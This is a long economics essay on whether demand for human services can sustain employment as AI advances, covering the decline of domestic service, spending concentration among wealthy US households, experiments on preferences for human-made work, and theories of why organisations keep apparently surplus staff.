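Servants were cheap by modern standards. Household budgets from the period suggest that their wages took 5 to 10 percent of a middle-class income, with an average of about 7 percent. For a household on £300 a year, the median salary in Outram's sample, 7 percent was £21. That might have to cover the wages of two servants, though the household also had to feed and house them. An American family employing one person full time at $15 an hour would pay about $30,000 a year, which is 7 percent of an income of about $430,000.

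Outram's results also give some reason to doubt that servants were mainly for show. Households with older daughters at home hired fewer servants, probably because the daughters did some of the housework. Households with school-age boys also hired fewer, which Outram attributes to school fees. If so, that money may have employed teachers instead of maids.

Richer households had more servants, though the number rose a little more slowly than income. Outram estimates that a household with £1,050 a year had 2 to 2.5 times as many servants as a similar household with £380. But as the country got richer between 1881 and 1911, the number of servants per family fell by 22 percent. One household that gets richer can hire another maid at the going wage, but when a whole country gets richer, Baumol's cost disease pushes that wage up. This is a problem for forecasts that assume everyone will eventually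 spend as the rich do now.

### Why did service decline?

The decline in servant numbers came after 1911. *Domestic Service*, an interwar survey of Merseyside, reports that the number of servants fell by nearly a third between 1901 and 1921, and that the war accelerated the fall. The 1911 census counted about 1.26 million women in private service. By June 1968, private households in England and Wales had 138,000 domestic employees, down from 216,300 five years earlier, according to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Domestic servants*. Roughly nine tenths of the 1911 jobs had gone, though the two counts use different definitions.

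The most important cause of the decline seems to have been that workers had better alternatives. According to the 1911 census report, the number of servants under 25 was already falling before the First World War, while the number of older ones rose. Among those aged 15 to 25, the fall was confined to towns, where women had more jobs to choose from. The report suggests that young women were increasingly unwilling to go into service. In 1907, a New Zealand newspaper noted that employers were complaining that they couldn't find servants (*Domestic Servants*, Papers Past). If the decline had begun because households wanted fewer servants, there would have been too many servants looking for work. Between the wars, Britain had unfilled jobs for servants even while women were unemployed. The government trained unemployed women to fill these jobs, but many women disliked the work.

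American figures support the same conclusion. Private household workers made up about 5 percent of the US workforce in 1900 and about 3 percent in 1920. Their share rose to nearly 5 percent by 1940, after a decade of very high unemployment, and fell to under 3 percent by 1950, after World War II opened up other jobs. In 1940 about 60 percent of employed Black women were domestic workers, largely because most better-paying employers would not hire them.

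Household machines probably mattered less at first. Electric irons, vacuum cleaners and washing machines spread through American homes in the 1920s and 1930s, when domestic employment was recovering. They may have done more to make the decline permanent than to start it, because a family that could no longer find a maid could manage without one. Households that burned coal and washed clothes by hand probably still needed servants in 1899, although Veblen claimed that year that machines had already made servants unnecessary.

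Falling inequality also reduced demand for servants. In Britain, the richest households' share of income fell substantially between the First World War and the 1970s, and their taxes rose. Domestic service has recovered somewhat since the 1980s, as inequality has increased again. But the number of servants per family was falling well before 1914, when incomes were still very unequal, so falling inequality can't explain how the decline began. Smaller families explain a little of the early fall, but the number of servants relative to the population was falling too.

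Some other service occupations grew as domestic service shrank. Between 1901 and 1911, the number of actors and actresses in England and Wales rose by 46 percent, from about 12,500 to 18,200, and the number of female nurses and invalid attendants rose by 20 percent, from about 64,000 to 77,000. These increases were very small compared with a servant workforce of more than a million. Most of the women who would once have gone into service eventually found work in shops, offices, factories, schools and hospitals, where much of the demand did not come from rich households.

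### Where service is still common

The International Labour Organization estimated that the world had 75.6 million domestic workers in 2019, about three quarters of them women. They made up about 4.5 percent of all employees. The share was about 15 percent in the Arab states, 8 percent in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 7 percent in Africa, but about 1 percent in Europe and Central Asia. On average, domestic workers earned little more than half as much as other employees, and about four in five worked informally, usually without social security or the protection of labour law.

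Domestic service does not disappear simply because a country becomes wealthy. The Gulf states are richer than much of Europe, and servants are still common there. Gulf households recruit mostly from South Asia, South-East Asia and East Africa, where the alternatives pay far less, and immigration rules often make it difficult for workers to change employers. A Swedish family may have a similar income to a Gulf family, but it has to pay enough to attract someone who could work in a shop or a nursery instead. Rich households have employed a great many people, but mostly where workers accepted low pay because they had few other choices. If AI eliminated many of the better-paid alternatives while making owners richer, rich countries could have many more servants again, for the same reason that Edwardian Britain did.

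## How much work do well-off households support today?

Few American households now employ a maid or a butler, but well-off families pay for a lot of work outside the home, in restaurants, nurseries, theatres and private schools. The number of jobs they support depends on how much they spend, which economists have found hard to measure, and on how much of that money pays for people's work rather than for houses and cars.

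### Who does the spending?

In 2025, many news reports said that the top tenth of Americans by income accounted for nearly half of all consumer spending. The forecasting firm Moody's Analytics had estimated the share at 49.2 percent. Moody's later changed its method to allow for taxes, and its estimate for 2025 is 45.8 percent, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). The share is much lower in the Consumer Expenditure Survey, for which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects spending records from thousands of households, at 22.9 percent for 2024.

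Moody's estimates each income group's spending rather than counting purchases, as Horwich explains in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?* (2026). Moody's uses Federal Reserve data on people's assets to estimate how much each group saves, then subtracts this from the group's disposable income, so any error in the saving estimate also makes the spending estimate wrong.

The result looks too high. The economist Antoine Levy points out that the top tenth receive only about 30 to 37 percent of income after taxes and benefits, and save a larger share of it than other people do. Americans as a whole saved 3.8 percent of their disposable income in September 2026, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Disposable Personal Income* (2026). If the top tenth had 37 percent of the income and saved none of it, they would do about 38 percent of the spending. They could do more only by selling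 assets or borrowing against them. Some very rich people do borrow this way, but a tenth of the population is unlikely to do so on the necessary scale.

The survey's figure is probably too low. Rich people are the least willing to talk about their money, and the survey captures less than 60 percent of the consumption in the national accounts. Hoham and Yang, in *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility*, found that the top fifth receive about 47 percent of income in the survey's sample, but 60 percent in a Federal Reserve survey that covers affluent households better. They estimated the top fifth's share of spending with a version of Moody's method. Moody's own estimate of that share, for households earning more than $175,000 a year, was nearly 60 percent in June 2026, according to Benzinga's *Mark Zandi Says Top 20% Of Americans Now Account For Nearly 60%*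 (2026).

| Share of US consumer spending | Top tenth by income | Top fifth by income |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's, 2025 and June 2026 | 45.8% | nearly 60% |
| Hoham and Yang, 2020 to mid-2025 | not estimated | 57% |
| Consumer Expenditure Survey, 2024 and 2025 | 22.9% | 38.9% |
| Official estimates that combine income and spending data | about 20% | about 35% |

Mark Zandi, the chief economist of Moody's, has said he would not insist on the 45 percent figure for the top tenth, but he is confident that their share has risen over the past three decades. Their share seems most likely to be between a quarter and slightly over a third.

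Economists also disagree about the trend. An official series that Horwich cites has hardly changed since 2000. Pantheon Macroeconomics likewise thinks the wealthiest households' share of spending has been stable for 25 years, at about 40 percent, according to Axios' *NY Fed confirms economy's K-shaped dynamics* (2026). Hoham and Yang find that the top fifth's share rose modestly, from 53 percent in the 1990s to 57 percent in the 2020s. Over the same period, the group's share of income rose more, from 54 to 60 percent, as did its share of wealth, from 61 to 71 percent.

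A Federal Reserve note (2025) also finds that consumer spending responds less to changes in wealth when high-income households hold the wealth. The BEA's (2026) estimates of saving are the most extreme, at 46.6 percent of disposable income for the top tenth in 2023 and 85.7 percent for the top 1 percent. These rates are probably too high, because the BEA's spending figures rely on the survey that misses so much of what rich people buy. Even so, if AI adds a trillion dollars to the value of shares, that money will probably pay for fewer restaurant meals than if it had gone to middle-income households.

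### What do richer households buy more of?

In 2025 the top fifth of households spent an average of $159,512, 4.2 times as much as the bottom fifth's $37,935, according to BLS's *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026). The top fifth's income before tax was almost 16 times the bottom fifth's. Many households at the bottom are retired people living partly on savings, or people having a year of unusually low income, so they spend far more than they earn.

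Imas uses the 2022 survey, when the spending gap was 4.3-fold, and argues that the gap is much larger for things with a strong human component, such as in-person dining, entertainment and education. The averages below come from BLS's 2022 *Deciles of income before taxes*.

| Average spending per household, 2022 | Bottom fifth | Top fifth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | $32,616 | $140,691 | 4.3 |
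| Admissions, club fees and recreational lessons | $140 | $2,329 | 16.7 |
| Mortgage interest | $620 | $7,473 | 12.1 |
| Air, rail and other fares | $263 | $2,146 | 8.2 |
| Furnishings and household equipment | $1,038 | $5,393 | 5.2 |
| Restaurants and takeaways | $1,466 | $7,192 | 4.9 |
| Personal care | $394 | $1,544 | 3.9 |
| Healthcare | $3,357 | $8,816 | 2.6 |
| Groceries | $3,624 | $8,524 | 2.4 |

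Imas is clearly right about live entertainment. He also seems right about education and the care of children and elderly relatives, although the survey has too few observations to give a ratio for the bottom fifth. The top tenth spent about 4.2 times the national average on education and 3.6 times on care, compared with 2.3 times overall. But restaurant spending rises only a little faster than total spending, and spending on personal care rises more slowly. Spending on mortgage interest rises much faster than either but supports hardly any jobs.

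Total spending is also a slightly misleading benchmark because it includes pension and Social Security contributions. These came to roughly $28,000 for the top fifth in 2024 and less than $1,000 for the bottom fifth, based on figures in a BLS report by Meyers, Paulin and Thiel. Without them, the top fifth would have spent closer to 3.6 times as much as the bottom fifth in 2022, and restaurants would look more like a luxury. Households in the top fifth contain about twice as many people as those in the bottom fifth, so their total spending per person was only about 2.2 times as high.

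### Do jobs follow rich customers?

In *Spillovers from high-skill consumption to low-skill labor markets* (2013), Mazzolari and Ragusa tested whether higher pay for high earners creates work for people with little education. They studied services that people could provide for themselves, such as cooking and cleaning, where workers with little education do most of the jobs. Suppose a lawyer can earn $100 an hour after tax and a cleaner charges $25. An hour spent mopping instead of working leaves the lawyer $75 worse off than hiring the cleaner would, or $175 if the lawyer's pay doubles. Higher pay should therefore lead high earners to buy more of these services. Ito (2017), reviewing the study for a Japanese labour journal, reports that in 2005 such services employed 25 percent of workers in the lowest-paid tenth, 19 percent in the next tenth and 12 percent in the one after that.

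Mazzolari and Ragusa used US census data from 1980 to 2000 and a 2005 survey to test whether low-skilled workers gained more jobs and higher pay in local labour markets where skilled workers' wages had risen more. They estimate that higher spending by skilled workers may explain a third of the growth in non-college employment in low-skill services during the 1990s. The estimate depends on separating the effect of this spending from other causes of local growth.

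It is also less reassuring about AI than it seems. The lawyer hires a cleaner partly because their own time is expensive, and Amodei expects AI to threaten well-paid work in law, finance and consulting. Someone who lives on dividends can afford a cleaner too, but has more time to clean and so may have less reason to hire one.

In his 2019 lecture *Work of the Past, Work of the Future*, the labour economist David Autor used the term *wealth work* for new jobs providing in-person services to affluent customers. He distinguished them from technical jobs at the frontier of a new technology and from the "last-mile" jobs left over when machines do most of a process. Wealth work shows that rich customers can support new occupations as well as more of the old ones, but the category gives little indication of how many people the new occupations could employ.

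Rich customers also affect how pay is divided. Wilmers (2017), in *Does Consumer Demand Reproduce Inequality?*, linked data on who buys each industry's products to data on what its workers earn. He argues that because affluent people will pay extra for quality and status, industries split into up-market and down-market producers, and a few up-market producers can take much of the gain. For example, a celebrated restaurant can charge ten times as much as a diner without employing ten times as many people per meal, and much of the extra money may go to the chef and the landlord. Wilmers concludes that wage gaps will probably grow within many industries if an economy relies heavily on very affluent buyers.

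### What happened when rich people stayed at home

Perhaps the clearest evidence that low-paid jobs depend on rich people's spending comes from the spring of 2020, when much of that spending suddenly stopped. Raj Chetty, John Friedman, Michael Stepner and colleagues studied it in *The Economic Impacts of COVID-19*, first released in June 2020 and published in 2024. Official statistics were too slow and too coarse, so the researchers used anonymised records of card payments, small businesses' revenues and payrolls from private companies to follow spending and employment week by week in small areas. They inferred cardholders' incomes from their home ZIP codes.

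High-income households cut their spending sharply in mid-March, and in the 2020 version of the study the top quarter accounted for more than half of the total fall. Most of these people had not become poorer. They kept paying for landscaping and home swimming pools, which didn't involve close contact with strangers, but stopped going to restaurants and hairdressers. In most recessions, households instead put off buying cars and furniture and cut back much less on services.

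The lost spending hurt businesses near rich customers most. By mid-April, small businesses in the ZIP codes with the highest rents had lost about two thirds of their revenue, compared with about 30 percent in the ZIP codes with the lowest rents. Within weeks, small businesses in the highest-rent areas had laid off about two thirds of their low-wage workers, while those in the lowest-rent areas had laid off fewer than a third.

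Low-wage workers fared very differently depending on whose neighbourhood they worked in, which strongly supports the idea that household spending sustains jobs. Government closures can't explain most of this difference, since spending changed little when states allowed businesses to reopen. The comparison is imperfect because expensive districts also lost office workers and tourists, so some of the missing customers lived elsewhere.

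The same evidence shows how quickly such jobs can disappear. Customers still had money, but they no longer wanted to be in a room with the people they had been paying, and they saved much of what they would have spent. Consumer spending and job advertisements had fully recovered by December 2021, but low-wage employment was still depressed in the areas that had suffered most. Chetty and colleagues take this to mean that a temporary fall in demand had led some people to stop looking for work.

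A fall in share prices is a more ordinary reason than a pandemic for rich people to stop spending. When Hoham and Yang simulated a year in which the return on assets fell from 4 percent to zero, consumption dropped drastically. It fell much less when they instead raised unemployment from 4 to 6 percent. They found that the greater concentration of spending since the 1990s had made the economy only slightly more vulnerable overall. The risk is presumably greater, though, for waiters and personal trainers with rich customers.

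### Are there really 50 million relational jobs?

Imas points out that the relational sector (education, care, hospitality, therapy and various local services) already employs nearly 50 million people in the US, or about three in ten employees. He doesn't break the number down, but it is close to the sum of three broad groups in the government's payroll statistics. In 2025, private education and health care employed about 27 million people, leisure and hospitality about 17 million, and "other services", which include hairdressers, churches and garages, about 6 million.

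If Imas did count in this way, the total is better understood as the size of the industries where relational work is common than as a count of relational jobs. It includes everyone in those industries, including hospital billing clerks and laboratory technicians. Fewer than one in five restaurant workers wait on tables, and few diners would pay extra to have a person wash the dishes. The total also leaves out more than 10 million people who work in public schools and universities, many of whom are teachers and do the kind of work Imas has in mind.

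Well-off households pay for only part of this work. Health care and social assistance employ about 23 million of the 50 million, and patients pay only around a tenth of US health spending out of pocket. Most of the rest comes from private insurance, Medicare and Medicaid. The survey leaves out what employers and the government pay, which is one reason healthcare spending rises so slowly with income in the table above. The BLS has to add these payments when it matches the survey to the national accounts.

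Jobs that insurers and governments pay for may well survive automation, but not because of the desire for exclusivity that Imas emphasises. People would want a hip replacement even if everyone could have one. Whether a nurse keeps such a job depends on taxes, premiums and what voters will accept.

Spending by ordinary households also supports many jobs. In the 2022 survey, the bottom four fifths of households did about 60 percent of the spending in restaurants, and the top tenth did 24 percent. The top fifth did most of the spending in only a few categories, such as admissions and fees, where its share was 56 percent. If AI took away the wages of most households, many restaurants would lose most of their customers, even if the top tenth kept eating out.

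### A rough count

A simple calculation gives an idea of how many jobs the top tenth support directly. It requires five assumptions.

1. American households spend $23 trillion a year, which follows from the BEA's figures for saving in September 2026.
2. The top tenth account for either 22.9 percent of this, as in the Consumer Expenditure Survey, or 45.8 percent, as Moody's estimates.
3. They spend 14 percent of their money on services that need many people. In 2022, the top tenth spent an average of $23,103 out of $167,200 on restaurants, education, admissions and fees, medical services, care for children and elderly relatives, and personal care.
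4. Every $100,000 of these sales supports one job. Restaurants take in roughly this much per worker or a little less, while universities and medical practices take in more.
5. Only jobs with the business that serves the customer count, so the calculation leaves out farmers who supply restaurants, and shops where waiters spend their wages.

With the lower share, the top tenth spend about $5.3 trillion, of which $740 billion goes to these services and supports about 7 million jobs. With the higher share, their spending on these services supports about 15 million jobs. That range is between 4 and 9 percent of the roughly 160 million payroll jobs in the US.

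Even the lower figure may be too high. The $23 trillion includes items that the survey leaves out, such as health care paid for by employers, and the top tenth may spend less than 14 percent of that money on the services listed. The top tenth reported spending $309 billion on these services in 2022, which would support about 3 million jobs, but that is almost certainly too low because the survey misses so much spending. The calculation also assumes that a rich customer's dollar supports as many jobs as anyone else's, which Wilmers's argument about up-market producers gives some reason to doubt.

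The total also leaves out hotel and airline workers, gardeners and cleaners, whose jobs all depend partly on rich households. Including them would raise it by perhaps a few million. But even if the top tenth directly support 15 million jobs, their spending on these services would have to grow more than fivefold at today's prices and wages to employ half of the present workforce, or about elevenfold if they support 7 million.

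## Will buyers still want a human when a machine does the job as well?

Most of the waiters, tutors and nurses whom well-off households pay today have never competed with a machine that could do their whole job, so we can't tell from spending figures whether their customers want a person or just have no good alternative.

A buyer may choose a person because the person is better at the task, because the buyer wants someone to hold responsible if it goes wrong, or because the buyer values human involvement itself. Suppose a parent thinks an hour with a $40 piano teacher is worth $50 more than an hour with a $1 software tutor. The parent puts $25 of that on the teacher hearing mistakes the software misses, $5 on being able to hold her to account, and $20 on the child learning from a person. The teacher keeps the work because $50 is more than the $39 difference in price. Once the software hears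 every mistake, her advantage falls to $25, and she loses the work unless she charges less than $26.

The $5 for responsibility is less secure than it looks. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, note that lawyers, doctors and engineers answer for their work in ways AI systems currently don't, but they think this advantage depends more on law than on economics. Companies could also insure what their machines do. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect taking on liability for AI's output to become a valuable business. But a firm that guarantees a million AI-drafted contracts may need far fewer people than it once took to draft them. Only the $20 for human involvement is safe from better machines, so the argument about households depends on how large that preference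 is.

### Wanting what others can't have

Imas traces much of this preference to a desire for things that other people want and can't get. *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) reports four experiments that tested this desire. In the first, people who had just earned $15 in a university laboratory could buy a custom T-shirt. Each wrote down the most they would pay, and the experimenter then drew a price at random. Anyone whose offer was above the price bought the shirt at that price, so nobody could gain by misstating what the shirt was worth to them. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to decide who would lose the chance to buy.

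| What was for sale | People | Who paid | Effect of barring others |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts at a random price | 118 | Anyone who offered enough | Median offer rose from $2.50 to $5 |
| One T-shirt, by auction | 274 | The highest bidder | Average bid was $0.78 higher |
| Art print, online | 446 | One in ten had their choices carried out | Average offer rose by $0.68 when up to three others might miss out instead of one |
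| Art print, online | 100 | Anyone eligible who offered enough | Median offer rose from $4 to $6 |

The $0.68 increase comes from participants who knew the others wanted the print at least as much as they did. When participants knew the others wanted it less, barring the others made no significant difference. This suggests people were responding to other people's disappointment and not just to rarity. About half offered more as the number who might miss out grew, but a fifth offered less.

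Imas's essay says that willingness to pay "roughly doubled", which is true of the median in the first experiment. It also says that the median nearly doubled in the last experiment, but the paper reports a 50 percent increase. The effect may have been larger in the laboratory partly because everyone there could see who had lost the chance to buy.

None of these experiments compared a person with a machine, and a factory can make a T-shirt exclusive by printing only ten. Exclusivity may also raise prices more than it creates jobs. In the last experiment, a seller whose prints cost at least $2 each to supply would have made more profit by turning away 40 of the 100 customers and making fewer prints.

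### Does it matter who made it?

In a newer study by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints that differed in how much AI had contributed. Imas reports that being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent and that of an AI-made print by 21 percent. He attributes the difference to people assuming that AI could always make another. In his interview with Patel, he described a stronger result, saying that bidders valued an AI print no more when it was the only copy than when it was one of 500.

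According to McGurk and Khachaturov, even slight AI involvement greatly lowered bids. This could be a problem for the jobs Imas has in mind. He told Patel that ballerinas are the wrong example, and that a better one is a doctor who leaves the paperwork and most other tasks to machines but still delivers the diagnosis and supports the patient. If patients react to partly automated medicine as bidders did to partly automated art, they may not pay much extra for that doctor. But they may care less about who fills in an insurance form than about who painted a picture.

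Many other experiments find that people think less of creative work when they believe a machine made it. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) found this "AI disclosure penalty" for creative writing, and Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* reports that it appeared across 16 experiments. Columbia Business School describes a study using 28 images, half by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol and half by AI in similar styles. People generally couldn't tell them apart, but they valued those labeled as AI 62 percent less. The premium for human work appeared only when people saw it beside AI work. A large supply of AI pictures might therefore help human artists, if buyers know which pictures humans made.

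A low rating may not mean that people will pay less, though. In an experiment with 654 people and real incentives, *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) found that participants rated a story lower if its label named AI as the author, but were willing to pay as much for it and spent as long reading it. Many consumers seem "unwilling to put their money where their beliefs are", Abel and Johnson wrote in an article quoted in *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (Porter, 2025). The result differs from the one for art prints, possibly because a buyer can own the only copy of a print, while a story is the same however many people read it. The bias may also be weaker outside experiments. De Rooij, who conducted a meta-analysis of studies of visual art, told PsyPost that the bias seemed particularly strong online and needed testing in galleries and museums (*Bias against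 AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*).

When people aren't told whether a human or AI made something, they often like AI's work as much as human work, or more. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed a test in which 11,123 people, mostly recruited through a popular blog, judged whether humans or AI had made each of 50 pictures. The median participant got 60 percent right. The 26 AI pictures made up 52 percent of the test and 55.6 percent of people's favourites. The test somewhat favoured AI because its organiser had removed images with obvious defects. Participants also didn't have to pay for their favourites. In a separate experiment that Chen and colleagues reanalysed, 230 people rated poems by ChatGPT above poems by writers including Shakespeare and Dickinson.

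But people also tended to believe that a human had made their favourite picture. They thought so 77 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent when others judged the same pictures. Among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 percent chose an AI-made favourite, and four fifths of those who did believed that a person had made it. It isn't clear whether they liked the pictures because they thought a person had made them, or assumed that anything they liked so much must be human-made. Either way, they could enjoy AI art while sincerely preferring human art.

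### Interviewers and drivers

Experiments with pictures and stories don't show what people do when they must deal with either a person or a machine. To study this in real job interviews, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two (*Voice AI in Firms*, 2025). The jobs were entry-level customer service positions in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI outperformed human interviewers in a new field study* (2025).

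eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer, even though applicants found it significantly less natural to talk to and technical faults disrupted about 7 percent of its interviews. AI interviews led to 12 percent more job offers, 18 percent more people starting work, and 17 percent more staying for at least 30 days. Professional recruiters had predicted the AI would do worse.

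This is strong evidence against assuming that people want a human for every important conversation, but weaker evidence about their tastes. The AI let people book an interview sooner, and Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* points out that applicants may have picked whichever interviewer they expected to impress more. Applicants also paid nothing for either kind of interview. The recruitment firm paid, and it still used people to evaluate the interviews and decide whom to hire. These recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes from an AI interview as from a human one.

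Some passengers pay more to travel without a driver. Obi, a company that compares taxi fares, found in 2025 that a driverless ride with Waymo cost 31 percent more on average than a ride with Uber and 41 percent more than one with Lyft. Of the riders who had tried Waymo, 70 percent preferred it, according to In Business Phoenix's *First In-Depth Analysis of Waymo's Entry into the Rideshare Market Released*. About 43 percent of respondents told Obi they would pay extra for Waymo, while almost 40 percent said they would pay only the same or less (CleanTechnica, 2025).

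Waymo was still the most expensive the following winter, with a median fare in the San Francisco area of $17.25, compared with $14.94 for Uber and $12.99 for Lyft (Obi, 2026). Some of the difference may not last, because Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) reported that people told Obi they would pay more for the novelty of a robotaxi. Waymo also had only about 1,000 cars, so it could fill them with the people who liked them most. The fares show that some passengers will pay more to ride without a human driver, but not what the average passenger would choose at equal prices.

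Imas would probably not be surprised about the taxis. In *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he says truck drivers may disappear because their tasks have no relational component. But many people would have guessed that a job interview has one. If economists can identify relational work only by waiting to see whether customers reject the machine, the idea won't help them much in forecasting which jobs will survive.

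Care, therapy and teaching matter much more for employment than art prints or taxis. McGurk and Khachaturov argue that a therapy client is paying for a relationship with someone who chooses to give them attention, which a machine can't supply however good its advice. They acknowledge that people form emotional bonds with chatbots such as Replika, but think this threatens companionship more than professional care, because many users of companion apps had nobody else to talk to. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show what patients or parents would pay. An anxious person who can't get an appointment for two months may also have nobody else to talk to, so chatbots could threaten professional care too.

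### What Starbucks can show

Starbucks' return to hiring baristas looks like better evidence, because a large company had its own money at stake. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, whom Imas quotes, reported that more people were staying to drink their coffee in the cafés. He credited better seating, ceramic cups and handwritten messages from staff on the cups, and concluded that "small details and hospitality drive satisfaction".

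Of the three improvements Niccol mentioned, only the handwritten notes clearly need a person behind the counter. A customer who stays because the chairs are comfortable may enjoy being around other customers, who aren't paid to be there. Extra baristas can also shorten queues and correct mistakes. That would make them better at the task than the machines Starbucks had, but better machines could remove that advantage. To measure the value of human contact alone, Starbucks would need to add baristas in some randomly chosen cafés and equally fast machines in others, without changing the furniture.

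The reversal shows that a firm can automate more than its customers want and may then rehire people to win them back. It doesn't show that most firms would do the same, or that Starbucks would keep the baristas if a machine could do everything except chat. The company told Fortune that it still wants to use AI where it helps staff and strengthens the "customer connection", and otherwise to "move on".

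### Proving that a person did the work

If most people can barely tell AI pictures from human ones, sellers can pass off machine work as their own. Suppose a buyer would pay $50 for a print made by a person and $20 for one made by AI, but believes that half the prints sold as human-made are fakes. The buyer will offer about $35. An artist who needs $40 a print will stop selling, which raises the share of fakes and lowers the price further. If a certificate made buyers 90 percent sure that a person had made the print, they would offer $47, and the artist could afford to spend up to $7 a print on getting certified.

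McGurk and Khachaturov expect buyers to rely at first on makers they know or commission directly, and later on certificates and trusted brokers. Content Credentials already attach a cryptographic record of edits and AI use to a file, but this record doesn't show whether a person's judgment was an essential part of the work. Software for detecting AI-written text isn't reliable enough to show this either. Cara, a portfolio site for artists, bans AI-generated work, but McGurk and Khachaturov say this is not yet evidence that buyers will keep paying more for human art.

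One proposal is to certify how people worked as well as what they produced. A certificate would show who created the work, who reviewed it, who is liable for it and who dealt with the client. Workers could take their certificates from one platform to another, so that no single platform could keep the premium for itself. The system would confirm a person's role without continuous monitoring, and independent auditors would check any score for how "human" the work was. Even so, certification could burden care workers and others on low pay, who could least afford it even though their work may be the most human of all.

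Buyers can more easily tell that a human is doing the work when the service is provided face to face. A café customer can see the barista, and a parent can hear the piano teacher. This is harder when a person is present but a machine does much of the thinking, as when a therapist reads out an AI's suggestions or a teacher signs comments that software wrote. Clients may then be paying for attention they aren't getting.

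### From T-shirts to millions of jobs

The experiments are strong evidence that some people will pay extra for human work, but they are much less useful for predicting how many people will make a living from it. Each participant made one small purchase, usually with money the researchers had just given them. Someone who once offers an extra $2.50 for a T-shirt may not pay an extra $39 every week for a piano lesson.

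Even a large percentage premium can be too small to support a worker. If an artist sold unique prints for $14.40 each and had no costs, earning $40,000 a year would take nearly 2,800 sales, or about eleven different pictures every working day. Artists whose work sells for thousands of dollars need far fewer sales, but few buyers will pay that much. McGurk and Khachaturov similarly think that buyers may pay high premiums for verified human work, but that the whole market may support few livelihoods.

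If parents want human tutors because most families can't have one, tutors will lose some of their appeal as more families hire them. A country could employ millions of tutors only if many parents wanted a human for other reasons, such as warmth or trust. The experiments on exclusion don't measure those reasons.

The household argument also requires people to spend a growing share of their money on human work as they get richer. These experiments didn't test that, because they neither made anyone richer nor focused on the wealthy people whose spending would matter most. People could prefer human work at every income and still spend a smaller share of their budget on it as they get richer. They may also not have time to enjoy all the human services they could afford.

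Imas accepts that the evidence is thin. He told Patel that economics needs "a Manhattan Project for data". He wants researchers to run *conjoint analyses*, in which people choose between versions of a product that differ in several features at once. For a medical visit, the versions might be a fully automated visit, one where a doctor delivers the diagnosis, and one where a doctor does everything, each offered at various prices. From the choices, researchers can estimate how much people value having a doctor at each stage and how quickly demand falls as the price of keeping the doctor rises. Imas also wants better records of which jobs are appearing and disappearing. He says that O*NET, the US database of the tasks in each occupation, is very poor and rarely updated.

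Conjoint studies usually record what people say they would buy, and Abel and Johnson's experiment illustrates why the results would need checking against real purchases. The studies would also cover only products that people can already imagine, so they could miss products like Patel's example of a drug, made entirely by AI, that keeps people healthier. No survey today can establish whether rich households would rather spend their next $10,000 on that drug or on a human tutor.

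## Why do organisations employ people whose work looks unnecessary?

Plenty of office workers, like Sammartino, remember being paid to do very little. In theory, useless jobs shouldn't last long in a business. If a firm makes $1 million a year in profit and employs ten people who cost $80,000 each and contribute nothing, it could nearly double its profit by dismissing them. If its managers won't, a leaner competitor can undercut the firm, or an investor can buy it and cut the jobs.

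The work may be useful in ways that are hard to see, or the person who decides to keep the job may not be the one paying for it. Godin argues on Seth's Blog that whoever pays for a job decides whether it is valuable, so outsiders who call it pointless are only substituting their own judgment. That is reasonable when a family spends its own money on a nanny. But a marketing director who hires an assistant spends the shareholders' money, and they may get nothing from the job even if the director finds the assistant well worth having.

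### Managers who want more staff

In *Parkinson's Law*, a satirical essay for The Economist, Parkinson (1955) imagined an official who feels overworked. If he shared the work with a colleague, he would create a rival for promotion, so he asks for two subordinates instead. In time, each subordinate gets two assistants. Seven people now do what one did before, and all are busy because they spend the day writing to one another and correcting one another's drafts.

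Parkinson supported the joke with figures from the Royal Navy's published budgets. Between 1914 and 1928, the number of large warships in commission fell by 68 percent and the number of officers and men fell by 31.5 percent, while the number of Admiralty officials rose by 78 percent (The Spectator, 1958). He concluded that the number of officials and the quantity of work "are not related to each other at all".

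But Parkinson never measured the work. The navy of 1928 had recently fought a world war and had to manage aircraft carriers and arms-limitation treaties, so a smaller fleet did not necessarily mean less paperwork. He also predicted, half seriously, that a department's staff would grow by 5 to 7 percent a year regardless of its workload. At 5 percent, it would double about every 14 years. The US federal government, however, has about as many civilian employees as in the late 1960s, although contractors now do some of the work.

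The economist Oliver Williamson made the idea more precise in *The Economics of Discretionary Behavior* (1964). In his model, managers must earn enough profit to satisfy shareholders, but beyond that they can spend the firm's money on things they value, including staff. Suppose an analyst costs $80,000 a year. The fifth analyst adds $80,000 to revenue, the sixth $65,000, the seventh $50,000 and the eighth $35,000. An owner would stop at five. A manager willing to give up to $30,000 of the company's profit for each extra subordinate would stop at seven. The sixth and seventh analysts do real work, but it is worth $45,000 a year less than their combined pay, and the shareholders bear that loss.

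This also explains how the surplus survives competition. A firm with a strong brand or few rivals can afford some waste, and its shareholders may not know how many analysts it needs. If the theory is right, such firms should have more surplus staff than others, and firms should cut sharply when profits fall. Williamson described firms that cut their head offices heavily in bad years without producing less.

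William Niskanen applied similar reasoning to government in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that the head of a public agency wants the largest possible budget, and that the legislature can tell whether the agency as a whole is worth its cost but not what each part is worth. Suppose each safety inspection costs $120, and its value falls steadily from $200 for the first to $120 for the fortieth and $40 for the eightieth. The agency should stop at forty, but eighty inspections are worth $120 each on average, so the legislature will still approve a budget for eighty, and the agency ends up twice as large as it should be.

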